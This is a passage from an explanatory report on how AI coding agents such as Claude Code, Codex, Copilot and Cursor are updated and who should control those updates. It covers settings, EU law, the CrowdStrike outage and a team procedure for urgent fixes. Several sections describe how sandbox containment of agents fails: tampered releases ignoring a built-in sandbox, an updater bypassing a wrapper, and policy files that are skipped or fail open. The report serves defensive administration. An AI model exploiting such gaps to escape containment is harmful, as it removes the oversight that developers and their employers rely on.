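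| CVE-2026-55607 | fixed at least 13 days before | fixed at least 6 days before | fixed on the day at best |
| Unannounced network flaw | fixed 4 days after the code change became public | fixed 11 days after | no advisory to prompt an update |

A one-week delay would have avoided the three tampered releases whose duration is known and still delivered the three announced fixes before their advisories. A one-day delay would have avoided the same releases and delivered the fixes six days sooner. The table omits Amazon Q because AWS doesn't give the dates needed to judge whether a week would have been long enough.

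For the unannounced flaw, an extra week would have lengthened Ana's exposure from 162 days to 169, or about 4%. The risk would have grown by more than that, because once a fixed version is out, attackers can compare it with the previous one to look for the flaw. If attackers are already using a flaw when Anthropic releases the fix, waiting a week could be very harmful.

Some tampered releases may also take longer than a week to discover. The intruder who stole the Nx contributor's credential used it in Nx's code repositories, and nobody at Nx noticed until the tampered extension appeared seven days later. The activity they missed involved a stolen credential rather than a tampered release, but Nx had dealt with a serious attack only nine months before.

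Waiting to update also protects users less if everyone does it. If all Claude Code users had waited a week, they would have run into the crash in version 2.1.120 on the eighth day instead of the first. Finding tampered releases depends less on early users, since other people can find them too. A maintainer discovered the tampered Nx Console release from a routine email about the upload, before reading any user's report.

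An age limit can still install a bad version. Anthropic fixed the memory leak in version 2.1.27 by releasing 2.1.29. Unless Anthropic also withdrew 2.1.27, a strict seven-day rule could have installed it a week after its release and kept it until 2.1.29 was seven days old. Ana would need a way to skip a version she knew was bad.

One compromise is to wait a week before installing ordinary releases but install security fixes at once. This depends on the vendor labeling the fixes. It would have failed for version 2.1.88, which had no release note, and for 2.1.2, whose notes didn't mention the sandbox flaw, although the other security fix in that release might have prompted an update. The exception also gives an intruder a reason to describe a tampered release as an urgent fix, so someone should confirm the announcement through a separate channel before skipping the wait.

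The better policy depends partly on the software. These cases favour waiting at least a day to update npm packages and editor extensions, which intruders have tampered with repeatedly. They give less reason to wait for updates to Claude Code's built-in sandbox, because it received four fixes in about six months, none of the tampered releases above was Claude Code, and the faulty versions in 2026 mostly wasted people's time. But these are only the cases that became public, and one tampered release of a popular agent could do more harm than all the delays in installing fixes combined.

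These risks also depend on where the sandbox is. A tampered agent can ignore a sandbox that is part of its own program, but it would still have to get out of a virtual machine. If Ana both builds and runs new versions inside the virtual machine, a malicious installer can't reach the rest of her laptop. She could then update the agent quickly with less risk from a bad release, or slowly with less risk from a flaw in the built-in sandbox. Any login keys and source code she gives the agent would still be exposed, and she would also have to choose how quickly to update the virtual machine software.

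## Who should control agent updates

Ana can wait a week before updating only if the choice is hers. At least five parties could claim that choice: Anthropic, Ana, her company's administrator, the maintainer of a package such as the one in Nixpkgs, and the maintainer of her sandbox. Each knows something about her machine that the others don't, and several wouldn't be harmed by a bad decision.

### Five parties with a claim

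Anthropic has the best claim to control updates for people who never open a settings file. A vendor often learns of a flaw before its users do, and automatic updates let it deliver a fix before announcing the problem. It can also reverse a bad release. But Anthropic doesn't know what Ana's wrapper does or where she put it.

Ana knows whether her tests still pass and whether she has a deadline on Friday. She is also responsible for the project and the login keys, so she has good reason to be careful. But she would have to follow release notes that sometimes omit security fixes, and she could easily postpone an update on a busy day and then forget about it.

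An administrator can test a version on a few laptops before the rest get it, and is responsible for the company's source code. But because the administrator's settings apply to every laptop, one wrong setting can stop every developer from working.

Package maintainers know where files belong and which other programs depend on them. They can also give users a reliable way to return to the previous version. However, they usually don't run Ana's sandbox. Many are also volunteers, so users may have to wait for a fix until someone has time to package it.

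The sandbox's maintainer is the only one of the five who knows exactly what the sandbox needs from the agent, which is a strong reason to let them test new versions. It does little to justify letting them hold back every update. claude-sandbox has one maintainer, who could be ill or on holiday when Anthropic releases an urgent fix.

| Who decides | What they can see | What they can break | Who bears most of the harm |
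|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | flaws, crash reports, its own tests | every user's agent, and wrappers it doesn't know about | users and their employers |
| Developer | one machine and its projects | that machine, and anything its login keys can reach | the developer and the employer |
| Administrator | the company's machines and policies | all of the company's agents at once | the company, and developers who can't work |
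| Package maintainer | file locations and dependencies | the agent for everyone who uses the package | the package's users |
| Sandbox maintainer | what the sandbox depends on | containment, or access to new versions | the sandbox's users |

The last column gives a reason not to let any outside party decide alone. Anthropic's reputation would suffer if an update exposed Ana's keys, but her employer would have to replace the keys and find out who had used them.

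### Three decisions that updates bundle together

Much of the disagreement comes from treating "updates" as a single permission. It contains three:

- which versions may run
- when a new version is installed
- who may write to the launch path

Before July 2026, Claude Code's self-updater on an ordinary installation installed the newest version when it found one and replaced whatever was at the launch path, `~/.local/bin/claude`. claude-sandbox's maintainer objected only to the replacement, but the fix turned off automatic updates altogether, so users had to give up timely security fixes to keep their wrapper.

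Downloading an update and switching to it can be separate decisions. An updater can download a version into its own folder without changing what Ana's command starts. Anthropic's rule for custom launchers works this way, though it protects only one file. The vendor can then deliver a fix within hours, while the wrapper's owner decides when to use it.

A sensible way to divide control over updates is by what each party knows. Vendors should publish fixes quickly, label them and withdraw bad releases. The administrator, or Ana if the laptop is her own, should set the range of versions that may run. Within that range, Ana can choose when to update, up to a deadline. Only the sandbox's owner, or an administrator acting for them, should write to the launch path. If a package manager installed the agent, it should also install new versions.

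This would have settled the conflict at claude-sandbox, because Anthropic didn't need to control the wrapper to deliver fixes. But when the only version with an urgent fix also breaks the sandbox, someone still has to choose between going without the fix and going without a working sandbox.

### What Claude Code's settings control

Claude Code has separate settings for versions and timing, but several have similar names:

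| Setting | What it does | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| `autoUpdatesChannel` | follows `latest`, or a `stable` version about a week old | the user can still install another version |
| `minimumVersion` | stops updates from installing anything older | an old copy can still start |
| `requiredMinimumVersion` | stops older versions from starting | sessions that are already open continue |
| `requiredMaximumVersion` | stops newer versions from starting | sessions that are already open continue |
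| `DISABLE_AUTOUPDATER` | stops background updates | `claude update` and `claude install` still work |
| `DISABLE_UPDATES` | stops background and manual updates | another program, such as npm, can still install a copy |

Besides delaying updates by one week, the `stable` channel skips releases with major regressions. Anthropic's *Settings reference* notes that Homebrew installations ignore the channel setting. Homebrew users instead install `claude-code` for the stable channel or `claude-code@latest` for the newest release.

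`minimumVersion` is mainly for people who change channels. If Ana moves from `latest` to `stable`, the stable version is probably older than the one she has. She can downgrade or keep her current version. If she keeps it, Claude Code sets `minimumVersion` to that version.

The required range lets organisations limit which versions of Claude Code can run. Anthropic (2026) introduced it in version 2.1.163, in the first week of June. A copy outside the range exits at start-up with a message telling the user to get an approved version by the organisation's own method. Claude Code accepts the two settings that define the range only from managed settings and ignores them elsewhere without warning. It also ignores a value that isn't a valid version number, so a typing error could remove the limit.

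If a company sets a minimum version, Claude Code still lets people with an older version run `claude update` and `claude install` so that they can upgrade. Someone who runs `claude install` may end up with a second copy that bypasses the wrapper. Setting `DISABLE_UPDATES` prevents this. Anthropic recommends it for companies that distribute Claude Code themselves and need people to stay on the version they provide.

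Both switches are environment variables. Anthropic says that when a company delivers its settings from Anthropic's servers, a developer in an interactive session must approve changes to environment variables, but most other changes need no approval. Ana could therefore receive the new version limits before she approves the variable that turns off manual updates.

Where an administrator puts the settings also affects whether they apply. Claude Code ranks settings from Anthropic's servers first, then device-management policies, then files on the machine. By default, it takes most settings only from the highest-ranked source that contains any policy. It gives no warning when it skips the other sources, but `/status` lists them.

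claude-sandbox's hooks are in a file, at the bottom of that ranking. If Ana's company starts delivering even one unrelated policy from Anthropic's servers, Claude Code should stop reading the hooks, including the one that blocks unconfined prompts. Environment variables are an exception, because recent versions combine them from all the administrator's sources. The switch that turns off updates could therefore survive while the launch check disappeared. There is no known report of this. An administrator can avoid it by setting `managedSourcesBehavior` to `merge` in the highest-ranked source, or by adding the hooks there.

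A user may also be able to edit a setting that looks official. Changing a policy takes administrator rights on a Mac or in the machine-wide part of the Windows registry, but not in the user's own part of the registry. Anthropic advises treating a policy there as "a convenience default rather than an enforcement channel".

None of the settings in the table controls who may write to the launch path. The operating system can control this if the wrapper, the agent and the settings are in folders that only an administrator can change. Ana's PATH must also list the wrapper's folder first, but she can normally change her PATH.

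### The equivalent controls for other agents

Claude Code is the only one of the five agents below with a known setting for both a lower and an upper version limit.

| Agent | Control over timing | Control over which versions run | What an administrator can enforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | two channels and two off switches | lower and upper limits | timing and versions |
| Codex | a setting for the update check at start-up | no known setting | sandbox modes and approvals |
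| Copilot CLI | on by default, with an off switch and two channels | no known setting | the sandbox, but not client updates |
| Cursor editor | `UpdateMode`, with five values | Cursor retires old versions itself | timing of the editor's updates |
| Gemini CLI | on by default, with an off switch | no known setting | the off switch, through a system-wide settings file |

Codex can check for a new version whenever it starts. OpenAI's *Configuration Reference* says to turn off the check only "when updates are centrally managed". That description doesn't mention the separate update check in Codex's background server, so an administrator should test both checks.

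OpenAI lets administrators control containment in detail. They can forbid `danger-full-access`, for example, and users can't override the rule. But in June 2026, OpenAI's *Managed configuration* listed no rule for controlling the version of Codex. Codex also applied rules from OpenAI's servers on a "best-effort" basis. If it had no valid saved copy and couldn't fetch a new one, it ran without them. A company that can't accept this can put the rules in a file on each machine.

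GitHub (2026) announced in February that Copilot CLI updates itself when installed through Homebrew, WinGet or GitHub's install script. According to GitHub, users can turn this off with the `autoUpdate` setting or choose between stable and prerelease versions. GitHub's *Command-line commands* also lists `--no-auto-update`, which turns off automatic updates for one session.

A project can't control automatic updates for its contributors, because Copilot silently ignores `autoUpdate` in a repository's settings. GitHub's *Enterprise managed settings* also lists no key for the client's version or its updates. Administrators can control updates to Copilot's plugins, one marketplace at a time. They can also require a sandbox and stop Copilot from running commands without it, but only on clients new enough to support that policy. To enforce the sandbox, they therefore have to control the client's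 version with other software.

Microsoft describes the same dependency in VS Code, which hosts Copilot. If a company's Copilot policy requires a newer client, the AI features can stay unavailable until someone installs it. Microsoft's *Manage updates in enterprise environments* therefore says companies that turn off the editor's updater should keep another way to distribute security fixes. It also suggests installing each approved version on a test group first, then checking which update policy is in effect.

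Cursor has the most options for timing updates. Its updater can check at start-up, wait for the user, install quietly when the user quits, or do nothing. But Cursor limits how long users can wait. According to Cursor's *Deployment Patterns*, a release can drop out of support about two months after it comes out, and users then see a warning they can dismiss. After about three months, Cursor can make them upgrade. A one-week delay fits within those limits, but a company that needs six months to approve software could be forced to upgrade before it has approved the new version.

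In both VS Code and Cursor, `UpdateMode` controls updates to the editor but not to its extensions. Someone who appears to work for Cursor confirmed this in a thread on the company's forum, *extensions.autoUpdate setting not available via MDM*, and suggested a settings file as a workaround. If Ana's agent is an extension, it could keep updating itself even after an administrator sets `UpdateMode` to `none`.

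#### When the policy is damaged

An administrator's choices also depend on what the agent does with a broken policy file. On Linux, Cursor reads its policy from `~/.cursor/policy.json`, in the user's home folder. If the file contains invalid JSON (the text format that many settings files use), such as a missing bracket, Cursor logs an error and runs without any of the restrictions.

The command-line version of CoCo, a coding agent from the data company Snowflake, fails closed when its policy file is broken. It enters a restricted mode and shows a banner, so the mistake can't silently grant more access. Snowflake's *Managed settings (organization policy)* also lets administrators set a minimum version, but that setting works only in the command-line program, and the desktop app updates separately.

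CoCo's approach is better for containment because someone will notice the banner and repair the file. With Cursor's approach, the administrator may still believe the policy applies.

### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in October 2024, partly settles who controls updates. It sets security requirements for hardware and software sold in the EU. Manufacturers must be able to fix vulnerabilities through security updates, which, where applicable to the product, must install automatically by default within an appropriate time. Users must be told when updates are available, be able to postpone them temporarily, and have a clear and easy way to opt out.

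The Act thus lets the vendor control updates by default but gives the user the final say on timing. It doesn't specify whether the "user" of a company laptop is Ana or her administrator, which their employer would need to know.

The law's recitals, its explanatory part, allow exceptions. Automatic updates aren't required where users wouldn't reasonably expect them, such as in professional networks where an update could interrupt operations. Coding agents are professional tools, but most already update themselves, so a vendor would have trouble arguing that users don't expect it.

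By the dates in the adopted text, vendors have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026, with an early warning to the authorities within 24 hours. The requirements on updates apply from 11 December 2027. A product already on sale by then has to meet them only if the manufacturer substantially modifies it later. An agent that gains features every few days would probably be substantially modified soon after that date, although a release containing only security fixes normally wouldn't count.

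The Act covers software that connects to a device or network and that someone supplies as part of a commercial activity, even for free. Claude Code, Copilot CLI and Cursor appear to fit. Codex and Gemini CLI are open source. Open-source programs can be exempt, but not if the manufacturer uses them to make money from other services, and OpenAI and Google sell access to the models behind these agents. A volunteer's free wrapper or Nix package is probably outside the Act. Regulators and courts haven't yet decided how these rules apply to coding agents.

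Two less prominent requirements could help Ana more than the opt-out. Manufacturers must provide security updates separately from new features where this is technically feasible. Ana could then install a security fix immediately and wait a week for everything else, which isn't possible when both arrive under one version number. Manufacturers must also disclose vulnerabilities after fixing them, though they may delay the details while users update. Fixing a sandbox flaw and never mentioning it, as Anthropic did in March, would be hard to reconcile with that rule.

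But the Act doesn't require manufacturers to maintain every old version. If a manufacturer has released a substantially modified version, it can limit its fixes to that one, as long as users can move to it for free and without extra hardware or software costs. So a team that opts out of automatic updates may still have to accept months of new features to get one fix.

The launch path doesn't appear in these rules. An automatic update could meet every requirement on timing and still bypass a wrapper.

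### The CrowdStrike precedent

Supporters of customer control can cite the faulty file that the security company CrowdStrike sent on 19 July 2024 to Falcon, its program that monitors computers for attacks. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million Windows machines crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but people had to repair many of the machines by hand.

Some customers had already chosen to stay one or two versions behind on Falcon. That choice delayed updates to Falcon itself, but not to the frequently updated files that defined what it looked for. The faulty file was one of these, so those customers received it at the same time as everyone else.

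CrowdStrike then began releasing such files in stages, let customers choose when and where to install them, and promised release notes. Its product depends on fast updates, so its decision to let customers control the timing weakens the argument that security updates are too urgent for customers to have that control.

Delta Air Lines put its losses from the outage at about $500 million and sued CrowdStrike, which argued that their contract limited what it owed.

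For coding agents, the most useful lesson is to check what a timing setting covers. An administrator who delays Cursor updates but not updates to its extensions leaves the same kind of gap. Delaying new versions of Claude Code also leaves one, because it doesn't delay changes to its feature flags.

The comparison has an important limit because a missing sandbox doesn't cause a crash. A staged release would probably have stopped CrowdStrike's file after the first few machines, since crashed computers are obvious. But Anthropic could have sent the update that bypassed claude-sandbox to 1% of users, seen no errors, and continued to the other 99%. Waiting a week to update would only have delayed the loss of Ana's sandbox.

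The CrowdStrike fault was also easier for the vendor to find, because CrowdStrike could have reproduced it by loading the file on an ordinary Windows machine. To reproduce the claude-sandbox failure, Anthropic would have needed someone else's wrapper and the wrong PATH order. Only the customer has that combination, so customer control of updates helps with this kind of failure if the customer uses the extra time to test the sandbox.

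### An urgent fix for a team with its own sandbox

Suppose Ana's team of 12 maintains its own wrapper. An administrator installs each approved version of Claude Code in a separate folder that developers can't change, and the wrapper starts one of those versions by its full path. Managed settings allow versions 2.1.320 to 2.1.326 and set `DISABLE_UPDATES`. Anthropic then announces a serious flaw and says version 2.1.340 fixes it.

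The team could handle the fix in this order:

1. The wrapper's maintainer installs 2.1.340 on a test machine with its own policy, because the upper limit would otherwise stop it from starting.
2. The maintainer checks that the wrapper is still the first `claude` on PATH, that a forbidden action fails, and that a permitted one succeeds.
3. The administrator copies 2.1.340 to every laptop, next to the old version, and raises the upper limit to 2.1.340.
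4. The maintainer changes the wrapper to start 2.1.340.
5. The administrator raises the lower limit to 2.1.340 and asks everyone to close their open sessions.

If the administrator raised the lower limit first, nobody could start the agent, and with `DISABLE_UPDATES` on, developers couldn't fix this by running `claude update`. Settings from Anthropic's servers can take up to an hour to reach a running session, so the team should wait at least that long between steps 3 and 4. The request in step 5 is necessary because the lower limit doesn't end sessions already running the old version.

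The lower limit also applies to copies that the wrapper doesn't cover. The editor extension and the desktop app's local coding sessions read the same managed settings, so the limit should stop old copies there from starting. Claude Desktop can hold a downloaded update for up to 72 hours before it forces a restart, but administrators can shorten that to one hour. If the company has turned off the app's automatic updates, the administrator has to distribute the new app as well.

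The decision is hard when the test in step 2 fails. For example, version 2.1.340 might store its login in a new location that the wrapper hides, and the maintainer might not be able to repair the wrapper until Monday. Running the new version without the wrapper would fix the announced flaw but remove the team's main protection.

If the flaw is in Claude Code's built-in sandbox, the team's wrapper still limits what an attacker could reach. The team could reasonably keep the old version inside the wrapper until Monday and open only its own projects. If the flaw exposes something the wrapper must let the agent use, such as its login token, the wrapper doesn't help. In that case, the team should stop using the agent or run 2.1.340 in a virtual machine with a new token.

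The administrator should decide whether to delay an update, since the company would bear the loss, but should base the decision on the wrapper maintainer's test results. The two should agree in advance on a deadline for ending any delay. Without one, a delay meant to last until Monday can leave the company running a version with a published flaw for three weeks. At least one other person on the team should be able to run the tests and change the wrapper, in case a flaw is announced while the maintainer is away.
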